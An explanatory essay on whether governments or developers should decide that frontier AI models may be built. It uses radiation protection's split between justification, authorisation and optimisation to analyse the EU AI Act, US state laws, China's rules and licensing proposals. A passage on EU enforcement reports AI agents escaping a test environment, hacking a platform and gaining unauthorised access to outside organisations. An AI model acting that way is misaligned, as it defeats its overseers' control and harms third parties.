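# Whether governments or developers should decide that a frontier AI model may be built

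## How radiation protection divides the decision between the state and the operator

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while a program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The developer later releases the finished model to users, but its own staff may have been working with it for some time before then. Lawmakers who want a rule to cover only the largest models often set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the rule applies.

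Suppose a company plans to train a model more capable than any before it. Its engineers expect the model to speed up drug discovery, but they cannot rule out that it will also help criminals break into power grids, or act against instructions in ways that nobody can stop. Someone, who might be the company's own board, a regulator or a minister, must decide whether the company may train the model. Someone must also decide how to make it safe, including which dangers to test for, how to guard it against theft and when to stop. These two decisions are easy to treat as one, because a developer that thinks it can make a model safe will usually conclude that it may build it.

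In radiation protection, public authorities decide whether a use of radiation may exist at all, and operators keep its risks as low as reasonably achievable. Applied to AI, the same split would have states decide which models anyone may build and developers decide how to make them safe. The comparison helps organise the debate about frontier models, where positions range from requiring a state licence to train to giving developers full discretion. It does not show that models should be put under reactor law.

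### The three principles and who carries them

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent charity that a congress of radiologists created in 1928. It cannot make law, but virtually all international standards and national rules on radiation are based on its recommendations. The ICRP added justification to its recommendations in 1977, according to its *Application of the Principle of Justification*, and the 2007 version, Publication 103, keeps it as the first of three principles.

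Paragraph 203 of Publication 103, reproduced in the commission's online encyclopaedia ICRPaedia, sets out the three principles of radiation protection. Justification means that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm", so that the benefit to individuals or society offsets the damage. Optimisation means keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of each person's dose as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and societal factors into account. Dose limits cap the total dose that any one person, other than a patient, may receive from regulated sources. The recommended limits are 1 millisievert (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year for a member of the public and 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, for a worker. The limits protect individuals whom the other two principles could miss, because a project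 can do good on balance and keep total exposure low while a few people who live or work nearby receive far more than everyone else.

ICRP gives the state the job of judging whether a practice is justified. The state must look for a benefit to society as a whole, even if some individuals do not gain. Medicine is the main exception, because the practitioner usually decides. The organisation that operates the reactor or X-ray unit has the prime responsibility for protection, and its managers remain accountable when they delegate the work or hire consultants. Regulators set and enforce the dose limits. In the UK government's *Radiological protection of people and the environment*, England's Environment Agency describes the same arrangement: the government decides which practices to allow, users do their best to minimise exposure, and doses must stay below the legal limits.

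ICRP argues for leaving optimisation with the operator because, when a regulator prescribes in detail how to run a plant, some of the responsibility passes to the regulator in practice, and in the long run the operator has less incentive to improve. The commission therefore prefers a regime that "forces the user to convince the regulatory authority" that its methods are adequate. It sets no dose at which the operator may stop optimising, but the operator does not have to reach the lowest possible dose, because it may weigh each reduction against the resources required. This differs from self-regulation because the authority can reject the methods the operator chooses.

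### Justifying a practice, authorising an operator, optimising protection

The safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, set the order in which the principles apply. The first decision is whether a practice is justified. A practice is a type of activity that adds to people's exposure to radiation or to the chance of it, such as generating power with a given reactor design. The government or the regulator must ensure that only justified practices are authorised, but justifying a practice does not give anyone permission to carry it out. A company must then seek authorisation, which the regulator can refuse. The conditions of the authorisation require optimisation for as long as the plant operates.

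People confuse these acts because everyday usage calls any of them a "licence". But establishing that nuclear power is worth its risks does not help determine whether a given company can run a reactor, or vice versa.

The standards allow some choice over which public body decides whether a practice is justified. Governments decide strategic matters, such as whether to have a nuclear power programme. A regulator may decide on more routine proposals, such as a new consumer product that contains a radioactive source. It should then take advice from an outside panel so that its staff do not impose their own preferences. In both cases, the applicant or its industry prepares the assessment of benefits and harms, and the public authority judges it.

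Some uses of radiation are rejected in advance. ICRP regards deliberately adding radioactive substances to food, cosmetics, toys and jewellery as unjustified without further analysis, barring exceptional circumstances. The IAEA's standards also rule out X-raying people for art or publicity. A toymaker cannot get an exemption by showing that the dose would be tiny, because the standards exempt small sources only within practices already found to be justified. In such cases the operator cannot overcome the state's refusal through better engineering.

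### One reactor design, from the minister to the operator

The UK has had dedicated regulations for this sequence since 2004. Nobody may carry out a new class or type of practice until a minister, acting as "Justifying Authority", has found that its benefits outweigh the harm it may do to health. In its guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), the UK government advises applicants to come forward before they have spent significant sums. The deciding minister must be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the practice. The energy secretary held this role for nuclear power in 2010, and the environment secretary has held it since 2020.

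The EPR, a large pressurised water reactor from the French company AREVA, has gone through all three acts. In October 2010 the energy secretary set out the case for it in *The reasons for the Secretary of State's Decision as Justifying Authority* (2010). The minister defined the practice as generating electricity with a certain fuel in a certain type of reactor from a named designer, without specifying a site or an operator. The *Justification Decision (Generation of Electricity by the EPR Nuclear Reactor) Regulations 2010* (2010) extend the finding to later developments of the design, provided the balance of benefits and detriments does not materially differ.

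Companies were then authorised one at a time. In 2012 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety regulator, granted a site licence to NNB GenCo, the company behind Hinkley Point C in Somerset. According to ONR's *Planning consent decision for Hinkley Point C* (2013), the licence carries 36 conditions, which give the regulator its powers over the company. The energy secretary granted planning consent in March 2013. The company also needs environmental permits, and the UK government's *Hinkley Point C permit decision on variation to permit EPRZP3690SY* illustrates how little justification and authorisation overlap. Officials dealt with justification in a single line citing the 2010 regulations, then considered whether the applicant would really control the site and was competent to manage it.

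Sizewell C in Suffolk is to use the same reactor design, but its licence took longer. ONR held it back in 2022 because of the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land, neither of which had any bearing on whether Britain should have EPRs. ONR granted the licence once the company had resolved both issues, but said that the licence alone did not permit nuclear construction to start (ONR, 2024).

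The operator must also reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and ONR can inspect, intervene or halt the work. For a new source of discharges, planners use a ceiling of 0.3 mSv a year to any member of the public, well below the legal limit of 1 mSv. (The average person in the UK receives about 2.6 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources.) An operator below the ceiling must still reduce risks further where reasonably practicable, since ICRP warns against treating such a figure as a target.

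A newer design, the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor (SMR), has so far passed only the first stage, but the decision on it shows more about what a minister weighs. Emma Reynolds, as environment secretary, found the reactor justified in a decision published on 13 March 2026, according to the UK government's *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The UK government's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR* weighs low-carbon electricity, security of supply and jobs against radiation doses, waste, environmental damage and the possible cost of a large accident, which could run to tens of billions of pounds. The assessment excludes local effects because regulators examine them site by site.

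Reynolds decided before the engineers had finished the design, so nobody could yet state the final doses. The decision relies on legal limits, on regulators who will enforce them, and on thousands of reactor-years of experience with similar plants. The company still decides how to reduce the doses. For example, its design leaves boric acid out of the cooling water, which reduces the production of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that nuclear power stations routinely discharge.

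The UK Parliament's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that both Houses completed their part on 13 July 2026. In the Lords debate six days earlier, the minister added that the decision "does not authorise the construction or operation of any reactor" (Hansard, 2026).

### Why a minister makes the judgement

Reynolds applied a modest test. ICRP requires only that the net benefit be positive, and does not consider radiation protection authorities responsible for finding the best available alternative. Applicants in the UK need not compare their practice with others that deliver the same benefits. In the Lords debate, Lord Roborough asked how the cost of electricity from the new reactor would compare with the cost from other sources, and the minister replied that the justification process does not determine cost-effectiveness.

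In AI, a model could pass a test of this kind because its benefits exceed its harms, even if a narrower model would bring most of the benefit with much less danger. In radiation protection, however, the UK government's guidance provides that important new evidence about another technology with the same objective can be grounds for reviewing a practice that ministers have already accepted.

ICRP also concedes that justification "goes far beyond the scope of radiological protection". Radiation may be a small part of the total harm, and the benefits, such as jobs or lower carbon emissions, lie outside the field. A radiation regulator can estimate how much a discharge adds to the risk of cancer, but it has no special skill in deciding how much electricity would justify that risk. The UK government admits that comparing the benefits with the harms will usually be subjective, and that methods for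 putting a money value on a radiation dose exist but are not universally accepted.

That is the reason for giving the decision to government. If knowledge of radiation could settle the question, the sensible course would be to hand it to the people who have most of that knowledge, at the regulator or in the company. Since it cannot, someone has to choose between unlike goods on behalf of people who will gain and lose unequally, and a minister can at least answer to a parliament for the choice. The operator knows the plant best but also stands to profit from it. (ICRP itself speaks only of the overall benefit to society, so the argument from accountability goes a step further than its text.)

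This reasoning fits frontier models fairly well. A developer's engineers may know better than any official how a model behaves, but that knowledge does not settle how to weigh faster drug discovery against a greater chance of a catastrophic attack. However, a government judging a model more capable than any before it would have less to draw on than Reynolds did, with no agreed unit of harm comparable to the millisievert and no long operating record of similar systems.

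The division could also change within the nuclear field. In November 2025, a review of British nuclear regulation led by John Fingleton proposed that planning permission, a site licence or the second stage of a design assessment should count as justification, according to *Unlocking the future*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Regulators would then decide the minister's question as part of their own work. The government has said it will implement the recommendations by the end of 2027, Nuclear Engineering International reported. An ICRP task group is also re-examining the principle of justification, including who is responsible for the final decision.

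For the company with its planned training run, the three acts would translate roughly as follows.

| Act | A reactor in the UK | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | A minister decides whether the benefits of a reactor design outweigh its harms | Should models of this kind exist? |
| Authorisation | Regulators decide whether a company may build and run the reactor at a given site | May this developer train one, and on what conditions? |
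| Optimisation | The operator reduces risk so far as is reasonably practicable, under supervision | How does the developer make the model as safe as it reasonably can? |

A "licence to train" could belong in either of the first two rows. It might mean that a government has judged the model worth having, or only that the developer has competent staff and good security. A regulator could issue the second kind of licence for years without anyone in government deciding whether such models should exist.

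## What the law requires now: developers inform the state and need no permission to build

Nobody in the European Union, the United States or China needs a licence to train a frontier model. The laws written for such models rely mostly on notification, meaning the developer tells an authority about a model, or publishes information on it, and carries on without waiting for consent. The laws differ a good deal in how early that duty begins and what officials can do with the information.

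### The European Union: early notice and late powers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and it presumes that a model is one if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under *Article 52*, the provider (the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the market) must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

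The second trigger makes the duty apply much earlier. According to Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers can know before training ends that a model will qualify because they reserve the computing power for a large training run well in advance. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidelines extend the duty to the planning phase.

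If the company with the planned training run books chips in March for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its two weeks to notify the Commission begin then. It can still start training the next morning, because the Act has no waiting period. Once notified, the Commission decides only whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk group, and putting it there cannot stop the training run. The company may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and the company must then wait six months before asking it to reconsider.

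A provider's obligations begin with pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice on how to do this, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Under the code, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It uses them to decide whether to keep developing, releasing or using the model, whereas in British nuclear power a minister makes the nearest equivalent decision.

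The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and *Article 92* in the European Commission's text allows it to evaluate a model, with help from independent experts and access to source code if necessary. Its strongest power is in *Article 93* of the same text, which allows it to request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

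By late November 2026, the Commission had publicly done no more than request information. The AI Office, its unit for enforcing these rules, sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 providers, according to Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

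That summer, an agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) from the US developer OpenAI had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A model from Anthropic, another developer, had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" "in extreme cases". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up with evaluations,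 removal from the market and fines.

The incidents also exposed a weak point in the Act's scope. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*), and some lawyers conclude that it cannot cover a developer's testing at all. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover a model even if its developer never releases it, and notes that a research model used only internally played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face break-in. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines both sides and treats the question as open.

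Developers can make extensive use of a model inside the company without releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and developers now use their models to help build the next ones. If the exemption is as broad as some lawyers believe, a developer could train a model far above the threshold purely for its own research and never have to notify the Commission.

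### Three American states: publish a framework, report incidents

The US Congress has passed no law on frontier models. A June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The duties on developers come from three states, apart from the less formal controls the federal government used that year.

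California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning, a threshold ten times the EU's. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework setting out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

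SB 53 covers unreleased models too. A large developer must assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, and must send a summary of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. When it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could die imminently. A large developer violates the statute if it departs from its own framework, and each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

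New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not take effect until 1 January 2027. RAISE now has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Reportable incidents include a model subverting its developer's controls or monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

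Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Unlike the other two laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

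| Law | Main threshold | Before and during training | At release and after | Authority's main powers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify within two weeks of knowing the model will cross the threshold; assess and reduce risks | Keep reducing risks; report serious incidents | Evaluate, restrict, withdraw or recall the model; fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
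| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; further duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a safety framework; assess internal use | Transparency report; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | Fine up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As California | Publish a safety framework | Transparency report; incidents within 72 hours | Fine up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
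| Illinois SB 315 | As California | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use | Transparency report; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; yearly audit from 2028 | Fine up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

None of the three states requires a developer to announce a training run before it begins, and none has given a regulator a power like the one in Article 93. The state fines are also modest for companies of this size. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois. Because of the revenue threshold, a well-funded start-up with little revenue could also train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without having to publish a safety framework.

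### What American lawmakers dropped

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned ones, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). The voluntary scheme of June 2026 did not restore the requirement to give early notice of training runs.

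California's SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety and security protocol and make sure that it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. CSIS counts the shutdown requirement among the bill's most controversial provisions, and finds it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Newsom commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which emphasised transparency. That September he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 1047.

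New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025 as part of the original RAISE Act, which barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, brought it closer to California's law. The amended act has neither the prohibition nor the original requirement for annual independent audits, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The maximum fines also fell sharply. They had been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement, but not the prohibition.

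Even the stricter versions would not have made developers wait for permission. The legislature would have set a test for release, the developer would have applied it to its own model, and the attorney general could have sued afterwards if the developer got it wrong. Releasing a model that was too dangerous under that test would still have been illegal, even if the developer thought it was safe.

### China: a filing duty that works like approval

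China's rules start instead from a concern about what a public service might say to its users. In 2022 the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it extended security assessments and registration to generative AI. Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, argues that this began as a light requirement that applied after launch. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values", which in effect turned registration into licensing.

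Loesel tells this story to warn Washington against reviewing models before release, but China's written rules describe a filing. The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms give a provider ten working days after its service begins to file the details. Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services applies that procedure, together with a security assessment, to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and does not mention a licence. In practice, companies have waited for clearance. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after regulators had approved it. The critics' description is therefore closer to how the system works than the wording of the rules is.

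However, the approval applies to release. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without this approval, but the state can veto the developer's plan to offer it to the public.

### Oversight of optimisation, with justification left to the developer

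The European and American laws mostly regulate what radiation protection specialists call optimisation. The developer identifies the dangers, chooses the safeguards and reports on them, and officials can penalise it for falling short. Before training, no authority decides whether the model is justified or authorises the developer to build it. China's procedure resembles authorisation, but it applies only to offering a service to the public.

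Oversight of optimisation is also looser under the American laws than ICRP recommends, because the developer does not have to convince a regulator first. California holds each developer to a framework that the developer writes itself, so a company with undemanding safeguards can comply by following them. The Commission has more power, because it can require further safeguards when its own evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk.

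The Commission's power to withdraw a model is harder to classify. If the Commission withdrew a model because the provider had neglected its duties, it would be acting much as ONR does when it halts work at a badly run site, and the provider could hope to return once it had fixed the problems. But a provider might do everything it reasonably could and still leave a risk that the Commission found intolerable. Withdrawing the model would then mean deciding that it should not be on the market at all, which is close to finding it unjustified. Article 93 allows both kinds of withdrawal, since its only condition is that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate".

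Such a decision would still differ from the one on the Rolls-Royce reactor, which covered a whole class of reactors before anyone had built one. The Commission would act against a single existing model, under an article that does not tell it to weigh the benefits. Its decision would also apply only to the EU market, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it to build the next one.

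## The case for a government licence to train a frontier model

Supporters of a licence to train want the company with the planned training run to wait until a government has agreed to it.

### Why consent should come before training

The argument starts with who bears the risk. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will be people who never used the model and had no say in whether it should be built, while the developer collects much of the reward. Salvador (2024), whose *Certified Safe* sets out a detailed design for licensing, regards this as a market failure that mainly direct regulation can correct. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that spends another six months on safety may lose its market to a rival. Salvador cites a report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date. The argument applies even to careful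 developers, because they too would be accepting a risk on behalf of strangers.

When a company harms strangers, the usual remedy is a lawsuit afterwards. Salvador, drawing on the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, argues that lawsuits would not be enough, because victims would struggle to prove negligence when nobody understands well how the models work, and because a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had paid for the damage.

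Governments have often waited for a disaster before requiring approval in advance. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Similarly, a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 led to the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that waiting for the first catastrophe may not work with a system that surpasses humans in general intelligence, because society might not recover from that catastrophe.

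The arguments so far support requiring consent before release. The case for requiring it before training rests on two earlier dangers, theft of the model and its use inside the company. A trained model is in effect a single computer file, and anyone who copies it gets what the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to make. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for such files. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that in 2024 no company met the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs. A rule that applied only at release would also not have covered internal use, such as that of the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

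A government could reduce these dangers with rules on security and testing, without a veto over training. The veto matters when a developer cannot meet the rules, or when nobody knows of safeguards that would be adequate. In either case, the right decision may be not to train the model, and the developer has the most to lose from that decision.

### From a Senate hearing to a worked-out design

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, RAND's president, told a Senate committee that the United States needed a licensing regime for AI. The idea drew much more attention on 16 May, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before another Senate panel. He proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. According to the law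 firm Pillsbury, senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which treated licensing as one option alongside safety standards, registration and reporting. They stressed that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, which makes it risky to wait for evidence of harm. They also warned against overburdening new companies and suggested that governments subsidise compliance.

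In September Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework that would license developers of advanced models. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The regulator could audit applicants.

Congress did not enact the licensing proposal Altman had supported, and his emphasis changed. By May 2025 he was telling senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported. The idea still has supporters in Congress. A bill promoted by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a federal permit for work on "advanced" AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

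### How a licence would work

Salvador's proposal adapts the FAA's type certification, the process by which a manufacturer gets a new aircraft design approved. A new federal agency would run the scheme. Developers would have to apply for any model they planned to train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the agency could also require an application for a smaller project if its design was unusual.

The company with the planned training run would first talk to the agency informally and report how much computing power it meant to use. A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior inspectors would then take charge of the case. The company's application would have five parts:

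- a description of the model, its training data and the way the company plans to release it
- a timetable showing how much computation each stage of training will use
- a forecast of what the model will be able to do at successive checkpoints, which are saved versions that testers can examine partway through training
- the safety measures that will be in place from the first day
- evidence that the data centres can resist theft.

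The forecast matters most, because the agency uses it to decide how much safety and security to require. If the company forecasts too much capability, it pays for protection it does not need, and if it forecasts too little, the agency may halt the run. Since forecasts can be wrong, the safeguards must also be adequate for a model somewhat more capable than expected.

Under Salvador's licence, the company may start training once the board is satisfied. It tests the model at each checkpoint and, if the results fall outside the forecast range, it must revise its later forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board could order a pause if, for example, the model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly. It could also order a pause if the new forecast would have led it to refuse permission at the start.

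While training continues, the company and the agency write a list of requirements that the finished model must meet. In aviation, such lists can be very exact. After take-off, a two-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions because of its unusual features. AI has few standards that precise. Salvador suggests, for example, a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test of bias, but expects early lists to rely more on general principles.

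After training, the company runs the agreed experiments. The agency, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of them and can add tests of its own. Salvador advises the agency not to tell the company which experiments it will repeat. If the model passes, the agency specifies how the company may use it, and any other use is illegal. Inspections and incident reports continue after release, and the agency can suspend or revoke its approval.

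In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Smith (2024) describes other ways to divide the permissions. Microsoft might need a licence for a data centre, while OpenAI might need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. American regulators similarly separate permission to construct a nuclear reactor from permission to operate it. A government could instead grant a single licence before development begins, with conditions that last through deployment. It could also license deployment alone, but refuse developers that had trained their models insecurely. Licensing only deployment would give the government little power over a developer that never meant to deploy its model.

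Salvador accepts that a first version might require approval only for release, and add approval for training once models become more attractive to thieves. Salvador also acknowledges that a developer might secretly use a model inside the company or falsify its test results, and that approval systems tend to favour older and larger producers, which know the process and can afford it. Salvador thinks subsidies could largely solve that last problem, but is less confident that a regulator could keep delays short without making its checks less reliable.

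### Access to chips as enforcement

A licence does little good if a company can train without one. Belfield proposes controlling access to the specialised chips used for frontier training, so that a company that refused to take part could not accumulate enough of them. Governments would first require notice of large training runs. Later they would ask for a structured argument that the run was safe, like those nuclear operators submit, and eventually they would approve each run in advance.

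Licensing is fairly practical because frontier training is hard to hide and few firms can afford it. Belfield expects that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide. By comparison, each dual-use good on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

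Auditors could also look for secret training runs, for example by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the developer's data stay private. Inspectors could visit to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

A national licence might drive training abroad. To prevent this, Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA and an agreement under which only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. But all the countries that control the chip supply would have to honour the agreement, even when a valuable customer or ally did not qualify.

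The approach also assumes that the most capable models will continue to need enormous amounts of computation. Belfield says that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the approach. As an example of how quickly efficiency can improve, Salvador notes that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. If efficiency keeps improving at this rate, a fixed threshold will eventually miss models as capable as those it once caught. A lower threshold would catch them, but the regulator would have to track many more companies and chips.

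### Safe enough, or worth having?

Under these designs, approval depends on whether a model is safe enough, and the developer does not have to show that society would be better off for having it. In radiation protection, they would count as authorisation rather than justification.

Under Belfield's proposal, a developer must argue that its training run is "acceptably safe". Smith would ask for secure facilities, rigorous testing and evidence that the model behaves safely. Mark and Scher want governments to approve models that are "aligned and safe". The Blumenthal and Hawley framework sets conditions on how well the developer manages risk. Salvador bases approval on experiments that demonstrate safety, but adds in a footnote that drug regulators ask for more.

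A 1938 law required American drug companies to show only that a new drug was safe. Since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. The regulator can therefore approve a cancer drug that prolongs life despite severe side effects, and reject a harmless pill that does nothing. The licensing designs for AI resemble the 1938 law more than the 1962 law. Even the 1962 test is narrower than ICRP's principle of justification, because it covers whether a drug works for patients, not whether a practice benefits society as a whole.

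*From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) comes closest to a wider test. It proposes that the law presume high-risk models unlawful until their developers justify them (a later version of the argument appears in Malgieri and Pasquale's *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, 2023). The developer would have to prove that its system was not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. This test goes beyond safety and, as in radiation protection, puts the burden of proof on the applicant. But a system could be fair and accurate and still do more harm than good, so this is not a test of net benefit either.

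A net-benefit test could be stricter or more lenient than a safety test. A model might pass every test for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but have the main effect of pushing rivals to train something more dangerous sooner. An agency that examines only the model's own safety would have no reason to refuse it. The same agency might have to reject a model that slightly exceeded its risk limit, even if that model could end a pandemic.

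In practice the agency could not ignore benefits altogether. To call a model "acceptably safe", officials would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and people reasonably accept more risk for a cure than for a toy. Officials would therefore be judging benefits when they set the limit, without having to state or defend that judgement. A British nuclear regulator avoids some of this difficulty because a minister has already decided that the reactor design's benefits justify its risks. Under the AI proposals, the agency would assume without examination that frontier models should exist. Salvador, for example, treats delay to American innovation as a serious drawback of regulation.

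There are good reasons to choose the narrower test. A minister can estimate the value of a reactor's electricity, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of them unknown before training. A developer asked to forecast the net benefit might produce little more than promotional claims. Safety requirements at least lead to experiments that others can repeat.

Still, the case for a licence began with people who bear a risk they never agreed to. A safety test can show that the risk is small, but not that these people receive enough in return, or that anyone accountable to them has decided that they do. The argument therefore supports a broader decision than any of these licences provides.

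### Free speech and the powers of agencies

In the United States, a licence to train would also face constitutional challenges. Mark and Scher examine them in detail and conclude that a carefully written scheme would probably survive.

One objection to a licence is that software is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the US government because its export rules required a licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption program. The courts protected the source code, which Bernstein shared with other researchers, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, which only machines read. The decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. On similar reasoning, Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the billions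 of numbers that training produces. They expect it to protect text that people write with a model.

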